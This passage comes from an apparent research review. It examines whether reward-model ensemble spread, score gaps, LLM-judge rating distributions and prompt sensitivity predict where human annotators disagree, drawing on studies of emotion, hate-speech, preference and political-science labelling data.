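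The researchers compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 and related models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. On items where a third to a half of annotators dissented, the reasoning models matched the vote shares better than the chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Yet asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their match in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself is probably not why the reasoning models did worse. In a sample of 40 posts, the reasoning models mostly assumed that every annotator would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

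Small models trained on human vote shares did better than any language model on several of the datasets. One reached a variance correlation of 0.554 on the Gab posts. On HelpSteer2, the only preference dataset in the study, the same kind of model reached only 0.020, while the best language model reached 0.230. How well a model predicts disagreement about hate speech is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts disagreement about preferences.

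*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that model uncertainty tracks human disagreement only weakly. The study asked four language models for the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment. The entropy of each model's answers had a rank correlation of between 0.204 and 0.235 with the entropy of the human labels. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes answers more varied, brought all four models' answers closer to the human distribution but did not improve the correlation for GPT-5.4-mini, which stayed between 0.21 and 0.22.

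Qwen3-8B matched the annotators' distribution best of the four models because it often answered "neutral" and so avoided large errors, but its entropy tracked human disagreement hardly better than that of the other three. Alies and colleagues found a similar effect with label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the given label to the others. On film reviews, it brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution than an ensemble did, but its correlation with disagreement was lower (0.135 against 0.212). Making every prediction more cautious improves the average match without identifying the items people disagree about.

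A smaller model trained on human emotion labels reached a correlation of 0.471 in the same comparison. The comments came from the same corpus as its training data, which may have included some of them. Inoshita and colleagues also included a far larger share of cases with complete agreement or complete disagreement than the corpus has. This probably raised all the correlations, because extreme cases are easier to tell apart.

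Where annotator splits are available, a developer can also train a model to predict them. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward a language model when its stated confidence matches the share of annotators who chose its answer, and they report better alignment with human disagreement on three tasks. Unlike the three proxies, the resulting score is a supervised prediction of disagreement.

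### Text complexity as a common cause

People and models might be uncertain about the same texts only because those texts are hard to read. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) examined this possibility using three collections of texts that people had labelled for moral foundations, such as care and fairness, or for personal values. They measured each text's complexity (including its length, vocabulary and abstractness), emotional tone, use of loaded words and names, and features such as irony. They then used regression to predict human disagreement from these properties.

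| | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in disagreement explained by complexity | 2.0% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Variance explained by all text features | 2.9% | 9.7% | 18.0% |

Complexity measures were the strongest group of predictors in all three collections. Complexity and emotional tone also affected the models' uncertainty. Models trained on the distribution of human labels matched the human pattern more closely than models trained on majority labels.

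The percentages limit the correlation these features could produce alone. If a model's uncertainty depended only on the combination of text features that best predicts human disagreement, its correlation with that disagreement would be the square root of the explained variance, which is 0.42 for the tweets, 0.31 for the Reddit posts and 0.17 for the arguments. With complexity alone, the limits are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.14. A real model's uncertainty would not depend entirely on these features, so their contribution should be smaller. Still, much of a 0.2 or 0.3 correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement could come from sentence length and vocabulary.

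If complex wording makes people disagree, a proxy that responds to complexity will predict some genuine disagreement. It will be wrong where complexity and disagreement don't occur together, for example on a short, plainly worded claim about abortion that divides readers or a convoluted sentence that they all interpret the same way. The partial correlation between the proxy and human disagreement, controlling for complexity, would show how much the proxy predicts beyond what complexity does.

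Surface features also seem to matter for language models. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion by how directly the words of a text reveal it. Models were best at tracking the share of people who chose an emotion when it had obvious markers, as gratitude and love do, and worst when it depended on context, as approval and realisation do. Across 28 categories, this score had a correlation of 0.51 with how closely models matched people.

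### What a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 supports

At a correlation of 0.3, a proxy shares 9% of its variance with measured disagreement, and at 0.5 it shares 25%. If both scores follow a joint normal distribution and a developer flags the fifth of items with the highest proxy values, about 33% of the flagged items would be among the most disputed fifth at a correlation of 0.3, and about 44% at 0.5. Random flagging would give 20%. This improvement is useful for deciding which items should get extra human labels, since a wrong guess adds only a few unnecessary labels. But the proxy is a weak basis for deleting items as controversial, because more than half of the deleted items would not be among the most disputed fifth.

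The same correlation can also mean different things in different datasets, depending on how many labels each item has. A correlation of 0.47 against three labels per item may be close to the maximum for any proxy, whereas 0.30 against ten labels leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. None of these studies used repeated answers from the same person, so even the best scores might track individual annotators' wavering rather than persistent disagreement between them.

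The higher correlations also came mostly from models trained on individual labels or vote shares. When trained on majority labels, the seed ensembles and dropout models in Alies and colleagues' experiments had correlations between 0.07 and 0.22. A reward model trained on merged preference labels is therefore more likely to show a correlation of about 0.2 than 0.5.

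## Tests on human preference data

Model uncertainty has so far tracked disagreement over chatbot responses less well than disagreement over emotions or hate speech. In the most direct test, ordinary reward models were no better than chance at identifying the pairs that divided annotators, while models trained on the full distribution of votes did moderately well. That test did not include ensemble spread or dropout variance, and no other experiment described here compares either measure with people's votes on individual pairs.

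### Why annotators disagreed

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses and said whether one was clearly better, slightly better or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response on a five-point scale. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a person's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong one.

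A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was strong. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then separately coded 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 and 0.62). The most common causes follow, with percentages that add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several.

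| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

"Errors" are mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators may miss or consider minor. A task is underspecified when the two responses interpret it differently. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server's qualities, while the other acts as the server and shows a command prompt.

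Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The list of causes makes this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. They also coded only diverging pairs. Many pairs that people agree about must differ in length too, so the 38% does not measure how much a length difference raises the chance of disagreement. The samples were small, and with 100 pairs, the margin of error on 38% is about 10 percentage points.

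Each annotator judged a pair only once, so the coding can't distinguish stable tastes from wavering. Pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses are better evidence of real disagreement, because an indifferent person has little reason to call one response clearly better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice more often when they had called a response "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better".

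These causes of disagreement matter when choosing a proxy. Nearly all training pairs differ in length and many differ in format, so a reward model has plenty of data on both. There is no obvious reason why a measure of what the model has not learned would be high when people disagree about length or format.

### Score gaps on disputed pairs

If a reward model has learned how people vote, it should give the two responses in a disputed pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the scores identifies pairs with strong preferences on both sides. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, some on merged labels and some on every individual label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref.

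| Score used to find disputed pairs | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap, Bradley-Terry model, merged labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Small gap, Bradley-Terry model, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Small gap, model of merged ratings | – | 0.488 |
| Small gap, model of all ratings | – | 0.481 |
| Small gap, Skywork | 0.494 | – |
| Small gap, Nemotron | 0.400 | – |
| Mean and variance, trained only on which response won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
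| Mean and variance, trained on strong, slight and tied labels | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of ratings | – | 0.648 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the measure tends to rank pairs in the wrong order. With Nemotron, a disputed pair had a smaller gap than an undisputed one only 40% of the time. Using a large gap to predict disagreement would have worked better, with an AUROC of 0.600. This reversal could happen if the model strongly favours long answers and people are divided about them.

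Chance is a simpler explanation for most of these values. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref pairs were disputed, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.04. Only Nemotron's value is more than two standard errors below 0.5, and it is the lowest of eight results for small gaps. The gap probably contained almost no information about disputes.

Pairs that most annotators saw as ties may have lowered the AUROC values. The model of merged HelpSteer2 ratings had an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie. A rule that flags the smallest gaps would therefore tend to flag agreed ties before disputed pairs, which would lower the AUROC if the test counted those ties as undisputed.

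An LLM judge showed the same pattern on MultiPref. It named a winner for 73.1% of pairs where people agreed on one, 73.8% of diverging pairs and 42.6% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%. The judge's ties, like the reward model's small gaps, were a better sign that people saw little difference between the responses than that they disagreed.

The result also counts against using entropy. In a Bradley-Terry model, the entropy of a prediction rises as the gap shrinks, so ranking pairs by entropy gives the same order and AUROC as ranking them from smallest gap to largest. Mean member entropy had a better theoretical case than spread as a measure of disagreement, particularly for models trained on individual votes. This experiment tested the single-model version of that measure, which failed even when the model was trained on individual votes. Averaging over several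 models might help, since seed ensembles did better than single models in the classification experiments by Alies and colleagues.

Ensemble spread differs from the average gap, because several models can have the same average gap whether they agree or disagree about a pair. A test based on the gap therefore neither supports nor refutes ensemble spread as a measure of human disagreement. The logistic curve inflates spread when the gap is small, but small gaps did not identify disputed pairs here. Spread is therefore less likely to identify them through this effect, and would have to do so through real differences between the models.

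The models in the last two rows of the table learned from the full range of labels. The mean-and-variance model predicts an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. It flags a pair when this quantity is low:

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

The researchers chose the weight λ using another 500 pairs with known votes. With λ = 1 and a gap of 1 between the means, standard deviations of 0.2 give a score of 0.6, and standard deviations of 1 give a score of −1. The lower score means the pair is more likely to be disputed.

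The most successful model predicts the share of people who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Its disagreement score is the predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s. If the model predicts that 30% of people would choose 1 and 30% would choose 5, the score is 0.09. If it predicts that everyone would choose 3, the score is 0.

The AUROCs for these models, 0.58 to 0.65, are modest, though all are at least two standard errors above 0.5. Having few votes per pair limits the AUROC any model can achieve, but a perfect proxy still reached 0.83 with three annotators in the earlier hypothetical dataset. The study does not report an AUROC for the difference in word count between the responses, which would be a useful comparison because verbosity was the most common cause of disputes.

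Zhang and colleagues also used the rating model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and 8 prompts were underspecified. These are plausible sources of disagreement, but they did not collect new votes or read a random set of prompts for comparison.

### The spread of an LLM judge's ratings

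An LLM judge that rates a response from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each number before it outputs one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the standard deviation of this distribution is higher when people disagree. This measure relies on the same idea as the three proxies, that a model's uncertainty shows where people differ, but it isn't one of them because it comes from one model and one prompt.

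The first test used 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of questions with several human judgments of the answers. The table gives the rank correlations between the judge's standard deviation and the standard deviation of the human judgments.

| Judge and task | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rates each response separately | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, rates both together | 0.19 | 0.27 |
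| GPT-4o, states a preference | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rates each response separately | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rates both together | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, states a preference | 0.02 | −0.04 |

Noise in the human judgments explains part of the weakness. The dataset's totals imply an average of about 2.6 judgments for each of the 961 comparisons. If the human measure had a reliability of 0.3, the usual correction for unreliability would raise 0.27 to about 0.49. This is only a rough estimate, because the correction was designed for ordinary correlations.

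Wang and colleagues consider it remarkable that separate ratings of responses A and B could predict disagreement about which is better. They converted the two rating distributions into the probabilities that A scores higher, that B scores higher and that the scores are equal. But the spread of those three probabilities tends to be large when the two responses have similar ratings. The correlation may therefore arise because people are more likely to split on close pairs.

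Asking for written reasoning first also changed the spread. When GPT-4o stated a preference on MT-Bench, its average standard deviation was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. People's disagreement about the responses was the same in both cases. A developer therefore can't tell whether a value is high or low without knowing how the judge was prompted.

The second test used 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses that several people had rated for five qualities. The judges rated the same qualities without written reasoning.

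| Quality rated | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Each judge rated all five qualities in one run, so its earlier ratings might have made it more certain about complexity and verbosity, which came last. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found a similar average spread for all five qualities.

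The result for verbosity is consistent with the finding that verbosity causes many disputes over preference. A verbosity rating measures how wordy a response is, not whether the rater likes it that way. Five people could all give the 356-word necklace answer the highest verbosity rating and still disagree about whether it is better than the short one, or they could rate its verbosity differently and all prefer the short one. The correlation of −0.01 means that GPT-4o's uncertainty did not track disagreement about how wordy a response was. It does not show whether that uncertainty would track disputes over preference caused by length.

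Helpfulness ratings are closer to preferences but can also differ from them. If one annotator rates two responses 4 and 3 and another rates them 2 and 1, they disagree by two points about each response but prefer the same one. The correlation of 0.24 is therefore not a correlation with disagreement about preferences.

People and models both rated five qualities in this dataset, so it could supply a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The reported correlations are only the matrix's validity diagonal, which compares people's and models' ratings of the same quality. The missing values include the correlation between GPT-4o's spread on correctness and people's spread on helpfulness. If that were also about 0.3, GPT-4o's uncertainty would not be specific to the quality it was rating. The highest reported correlation was for correctness, where difficult facts could make both people and models unsure.

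Wang and colleagues also tried a version of HelpSteer2 in which people compared responses directly, which is the closest test of preferences. They found no correlation between the variance of the judges' predictions and annotator disagreement. But the order of the responses strongly biased both judges, so the result may reflect that bias more than the measure itself.

When GPT-4o judged responses on MT-Bench, its rating distributions nearly always had a single peak. If half of all people would rate a response 2 and half would rate it 8, the distribution of their ratings has two peaks. Wang and colleagues measured how much probability they would have to add to a distribution to leave only one peak, as a share of the new total. This measure would be 0.71 in the example, but for GPT-4o it averaged 0.012 without reasoning and 0.000 with reasoning. So even where the width of the judge's distribution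 tracked human disagreement, the distribution did not represent a split between people who would rate a response low and people who would rate it high.

### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

Seed ensembles are closer to the proxy developers use. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and compared their scores on the RewardBench benchmark. The table gives the average variance across the ten models.

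| Type of prompt | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the gap between responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The gap removes constant offsets between the models' scores, and its variance is much smaller, especially for reasoning.

The experiment can't test whether the last column reflects human disagreement, because RewardBench has only one preferred response per pair and no record of how people voted. Human disagreement could explain the pattern, since people have different tastes in conversation and different views on safety, while reasoning problems usually have a correct answer. Banerjee and colleagues describe the variance as uncertainty in the reward models.

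They also conclude from the gaps that the models can imply different preferences, but the variance can be large even when the models imply nearly the same preference. Suppose three models score a pair of responses with gaps of 4.5, 6 and 7.5. The sample variance is 2.25, close to the average for Chat, but under the Bradley-Terry formula every model gives the same response at least a 98.9% chance of being preferred. If models differ mainly in the scale of their scores, the variance will be largest for pairs with a large gap, which are often easy.

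The difference between the two chat categories fits this explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o with written reasoning chose the preferred response in about 97% of Chat pairs and 75% of Chat Hard pairs. Yet the variance of the gap was about three times as large for Chat. If gap variance mainly identified close or difficult pairs, one would expect it to be larger for Chat Hard than for Chat. The comparison is only suggestive because it involves different models.

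In the paper's opening example, the ten models gave widely varying scores to a factual answer about who created Superman. People are unlikely to disagree about that fact, although they could disagree about the style of the answer.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, a companion paper by the same researchers, lists three reasons why rewards vary: limited training data, randomness in training, and differences of opinion when people or AI systems supply scores directly. The ten models were trained on the same set of labels, so differences of opinion can't explain why their rewards differ from one another.

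The companion paper used the variance to make language model training more cautious, by discouraging changes where the reward models disagreed. With GPT-2, this reduced the share of training runs that ended with a worse model than they started with from 29% to 5%, as measured by a larger reward model. The result supports using the variance to guard against errors in a reward model, but the experiment didn't involve human votes.

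A second set of experiments in the companion paper simulated human disagreement. The researchers told language models to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores for a text, with a wider range if people would probably disagree strongly. They calculated the variance from the width of the range and used the midpoint as the true reward. The simulated disagreement and the standard for judging success therefore came from the same model output.

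Neither paper's results can show whether seed-ensemble spread identifies the pairs people disagree about. Individual votes are available for MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, so researchers could test ensemble spread and dropout variance on real preferences without collecting new labels.

### Models trained on people's votes

Some methods do use people's votes to train a model of disagreement. One option is to predict both a mean and a variance for the reward of each response:

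P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows that comparisons alone can't determine the size of the variances. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the preference probability is 0.76. Multiplying both means and both standard deviations by ten makes the variances a hundred times larger but leaves this probability unchanged, so both models fit the same votes equally well.

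The paper fixes the scale with two "anchors", which record whether each response exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1 on the reward scale. If 84% of people place a response above the low standard and 50% place it above the high one, its mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2. If 98% rather than 84% place it above the low standard, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is only about 1.

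Zhang and colleagues' labels similarly fix the scale of the rewards. Their best mean-and-variance model treats a reward gap of less than 0.5 as a tie and a gap of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. The version trained only on which response won has no such cut-offs, and it was worse at finding disputes in both datasets.

In a simulation where the votes and anchors came from the same known distribution, the anchored model recovered both the mean and the variance. In experiments on real preference data, another reward model or an LLM judge supplied the anchors. Each response received one yes-or-no label for each standard, based on a single model's score, so the anchors contained no information about how many people would agree. The variance the model learned may therefore partly reflect how predictable those scores were.

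The main evidence from real data is a gain in accuracy. After training on MultiPref, the standard Bradley-Terry model chose the preferred response for 71.7% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 82.1% for the version with anchors from Skywork. But the anchors also gave the model Skywork's judgments of quality, which could have raised accuracy even if the learned variance was unrelated to human disagreement. The researchers also discarded pairs with even votes, which are the clearest examples of a divided population.

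*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead fits an ensemble of reward models to the vote shares. The researchers add one model at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones, and test the ensemble on pairs from unseen prompts. With only two to four models, the ensemble had a smaller squared error than the best possible single reward model, which always sides with the majority.

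That baseline is easy to beat on some datasets. If a share m of annotators choose the majority response, a single reward model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of (1 − m)². Predicting an even split gives an error of (m − 0.5)². The first error minus the second is

(1 − m)² − (m − 0.5)² = 0.75 − m

The average majority share in MultiPref is 63%, so predicting an even split for every pair would beat the single model by 0.12 without identifying any disputed pairs. In HelpSteer2, where the average is 74%, the same prediction would beat the single model by 0.01. On a set of Reddit summaries with an average majority of 84%, it would do worse than the single model by 0.09, so the ensemble must have learned something about how people voted.

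According to the paper, the individual models do not correspond to groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same vote shares and the training data do not identify the annotators.

These methods suggest that the text of a prompt and its responses contains some information about how people will divide, but they do not show that ordinary ensemble spread captures it. Training on vote shares penalises a model for predicting near-unanimity when people are split. A seed ensemble trained on merged labels is not penalised for this. Collecting more votes should usually reduce that ensemble's spread, but improve the predictions of a model trained to predict disagreement directly.

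## Tests with reworded prompts and panels of language models

A researcher can get a disagreement score from language models without training anything, by asking several models the same question, or one model the same question in several wordings, and counting how often the answers differ. Nakamura, Tan and Yean compared both kinds of score with disagreement between people in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Their texts came from political science and did not concern preferences.

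### Thirteen models and three coders

The researchers took 14 published studies, chose one concept from each (such as negative campaigning, gun control or climate security) and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Thirteen models from six developers then answered yes or no for every text, following a codebook that defines the concept and gives rules for applying it. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the same texts using the same codebooks. They did not practise together or discuss hard cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

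The paper measures disagreement across the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This measure is 0 when all models agree, 0.26 when they vote 11–2, and 0.5 when they split evenly. The table compares texts on which all three coders agreed with texts on which one disagreed. The "more reliable" tasks are the seven where the coders' Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.4.

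| | Model disagreement, coders unanimous | Model disagreement, coders split | Difference (95% interval) | Unanimous and split texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable tasks | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.175 (0.120 to 0.229) | 565 and 135 |
| Less reliable tasks | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.154 (0.091 to 0.217) | 440 and 260 |

These averages set a minimum for the correlation between the two kinds of disagreement. In the more reliable tasks, 19% of texts were split, so the gap of 0.175 contributes a variance of 0.19 × 0.81 × 0.175², or about 0.0048. Scores between 0 and 0.5 with an average of 0.109 can have a variance of at most 0.109 × (0.5 − 0.109), or 0.043. The correlation is therefore at least √(0.0048/0.043), about 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the less reliable tasks. In the classification experiments by Alies and colleagues, which used different tasks, the correlations were only 0.07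 to 0.22 for seed ensembles and dropout models trained on majority labels.

Part of the correlation could come from differences between tasks. On "emotive rhetoric", the coders agreed no more than they would by chance, and that task supplied 70 of the 260 split texts in the second row. If the models also disagreed more on all of that task's texts, the comparison would partly be between tasks rather than between texts.

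Three further tasks help to rule this out, because Nakamura and colleagues analysed each one separately, using codebooks written by other researchers. Model disagreement was again higher where the three coders split, by 0.137 to 0.227. Two of these tasks also had labels from the original coders, who took no part in the new study. The gaps were 0.141 and 0.088 with those labels, compared with 0.227 and 0.148 with the team's own. The interval for the smallest gap just included zero (−0.003 to 0.178). The groups of coders differed in size, so a split did not mean quite the same thing in each.

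Individual models' answers were consistent with this. In the more reliable tasks, a model gave the same answer as a held-out coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they disagreed. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no label, the third always forms a 2–1 majority with one of them. The models therefore matched the majority about two-thirds of the time, as a coder picked at random from the three would.

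### Which people the panel tracks

The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, at least ten per task, to code 20 texts from each task, the ten on which the models disagreed most and the ten on which they disagreed least. The workers' disagreement averaged 0.38 on texts that divided the models and 0.24 on texts that did not. Leaving out texts with intermediate model disagreement would inflate a correlation but has less effect on the regression slope. The slope implies that crowd disagreement rises by about 0.17 as the models go from unanimous to evenly divided.

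For two tasks, five specialists coded the same 20 texts per task as the crowd workers. Pairs of specialists agreed on 93% of the texts with low model disagreement and 60% of those with high model disagreement. Crowd workers agreed with one another on 60% of the low-disagreement texts and 66% of the high-disagreement texts. In these tasks, disagreement among the panel's models tracked disagreement among specialists but not among crowd workers.

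*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found a similar gap in ratings of quality. On 1,600 summaries, one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd's average scores were reliable, so noise does not explain the difference. The experts also predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Measures of disagreement may depend just as much on who the raters are.

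### Prompt variants and repeated runs

Nakamura and colleagues then looked for disagreement within each of seven open models. They divided the prompt into six components, including the definition of the topic, the classification rules and an instruction to reason step by step. Including or omitting each component produced 64 prompts. Separately, they ran each model ten times at a temperature of 1.0 and recorded whether the label ever changed.

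In the table, the number before each arrow is for texts the coders agreed on, and the number after it is for texts they split on. The first two columns use 2p(1 − p), calculated across models in the first row and across prompts in the others. The last column gives the share of texts whose label changed at least once.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks | Ten runs, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
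| Panel of 13 models | 0.075 → 0.250 | 0.085 → 0.239 | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.041 → 0.165 | 0.055 → 0.177 | 0.112 → 0.406 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.084 → 0.181 | 0.108 → 0.235 | 0.131 → 0.308 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 → 0.135 | 0.040 → 0.111 | 0.010 → 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.053 → 0.161 | 0.056 → 0.131 | 0.020 → 0.019 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.058 → 0.157 | 0.071 → 0.132 | 0.009 → 0.020 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.072 → 0.137 | 0.095 → 0.196 | 0.021 → 0.033 |
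| Mistral 7B | 0.186 → 0.173 | 0.217 → 0.190 | 0.119 → 0.150 |

Six of the seven models were more sensitive to changes in the prompt where the coders disagreed. Mistral 7B, the oldest, was slightly more sensitive where they agreed. This reversal was statistically significant in the less reliable tasks when the researchers measured disagreement by entropy instead. In the more reliable tasks, Mistral's sensitivity score on texts the coders agreed about (0.186) was higher than any other model's score on texts they disagreed about. A sensitivity score therefore means little unless we know which model produced it.

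Repeated runs were informative for only three models. Applying GPT-OSS's rates to all 1,400 texts implies that the coders disagreed on about 59% of the texts where its answer changed between runs, compared with 28% of texts overall. Flagging those texts would have identified 41% of the texts that divided the coders. For Qwen2.5-14B, the coders disagreed on about 70% of the texts where its answer changed, but flagging them would have identified only 6% of the texts that divided the coders, because the model almost never changed its answer.

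The 64 prompts differ in more than wording, because some omit the classification rules, which a model may need to place a borderline text. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is therefore dependence on the rules, which may explain why it is high on the texts that coders found hard to place.

### The missing cells

The study compares three model methods with one human criterion, and all three pass Campbell and Fiske's test of convergent validity for at least some models. It lacks most of what a test of discriminant validity would need. No coder labelled the same text twice under the same instructions, so there is no measure of how much individual coders waver. The paper also does not report how strongly the three model scores correlate with one another across texts, so they might identify the same texts or quite different ones.

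A measure of how close each text comes to the topic would be especially useful. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so probably many texts were far from the topic and gave nobody a reason to disagree. A program that only looked for words related to the topic might then predict both human and model disagreement, as a slur detector could in the hate-speech example.

The researchers tested whether six properties of the texts predicted disagreement: length, rare words, hedging, unclear pronouns, negation, and defects such as misspellings. Only length predicted disagreement among the coders, and none significantly predicted disagreement among the models. This makes it less likely that surface complexity explains the result, but the researchers did not recalculate the link between human and model disagreement with these properties held constant.

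Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts and coding rules is a shared source of disagreement. The correlations fit this conclusion, but an experiment in which the researchers rewrote one codebook is better evidence for it.

### Judges that change their verdicts

LLM judges can also be so unstable that their sensitivity to wording seems to have little to do with people. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models an original judging prompt and four paraphrases. One prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and a paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Human reviewers rated how closely the pairs of prompts matched in the task they asked for, giving an average of 76 out of 100.

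Over five runs with an unchanged prompt and a temperature close to zero, a judge's verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.89. With the paraphrases, the paper's headline kappa is 0.24, although the average in its main results table is 0.40. Five runs of an unchanged prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave 0.39, so by the table's average, rewording the prompt reduced agreement about as much as random sampling at that temperature did.

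People were much more consistent. Ten annotators who worked from the same set of paraphrased instructions reached a kappa of 0.80. Two earlier studies had found that rewording guidelines lowered agreement between people by 0.09 and 0.11.

This is consistent with the results from political science, because a proxy can rank items usefully even when most of what it measures comes from the model. In the more reliable coding tasks, the panel disagreed more than three times as much on split texts as on unanimous ones. But there were four times as many unanimous texts, so they accounted for 56% of the panel's total disagreement. They also accounted for 51% of GPT-OSS's sensitivity to the prompt and 82% of Mistral's. Kappa falls whenever a verdict changes, on any item, while the ranking depends only on whether changes are more common on the items that divide people.

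Subasic and colleagues did not test whether their judges changed more often on those items. They compared verdicts with human scores on three datasets and found that wording made almost no difference to the correlation (on one dataset, 0.42 for the original prompt and 0.44 for the best paraphrase). The correlation was higher when they used only verdicts that more than half of the wordings supported. On two of the datasets, it rose from about 0.55, the average over all wordings, to more than 0.6. The judge's score therefore seems to be further from the human score on items where its verdict changes with the wording. This could be because people disagree about those items or because the judge is wrong.

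The pattern across tasks is not clear either. Verdicts were more stable when the judges rated whether an answer was supported by evidence (kappa 0.69) or correct (0.47) than when they rated open-ended quality (0.28), where people probably differ more. But the tasks used different rating scales, which also affects kappa. When the researchers used the judges to rank four models, the order changed in 43% of comparisons for correctness on one question set and in none for quality on one dialogue set.

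### Ambiguity and sensitivity for a single item

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to separate these influences for each item. They fit this model to the probability p that a judge gives to answer A:

logit(p) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + error

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference on item i, a_j describes how judge j responds to that preference, and b_j is how far judge j leans towards A in general. A change in conditions, such as swapping the order of the answers or using a stricter rubric, has an effect δ_c on the whole panel and an additional effect κ_jc on judge j.

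The model produces three scores. Pooled ambiguity is the entropy of the panel's average predicted preference. Mismatch is high when a judge's probability differs from what the other judges imply, or when the judge is unsure. Perturbation sensitivity is how much the predicted probability changes, on average, when conditions change.

Ambiguity and sensitivity are related through the model's structure. Neither δ_c nor κ_jc depends on the item, so each change in conditions shifts a given judge's log-odds by the same amount on every item. That shift changes the probability most when the probability is near 0.5, so differences in sensitivity between items come mainly from how strong the panel's preference is, which also determines ambiguity. The two scores can still diverge. On one pair from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, every judge chose A under the original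 conditions, while the recorded human preference was for B. The pair's ambiguity was at the 65th percentile, but its sensitivity was at the top of the scale.

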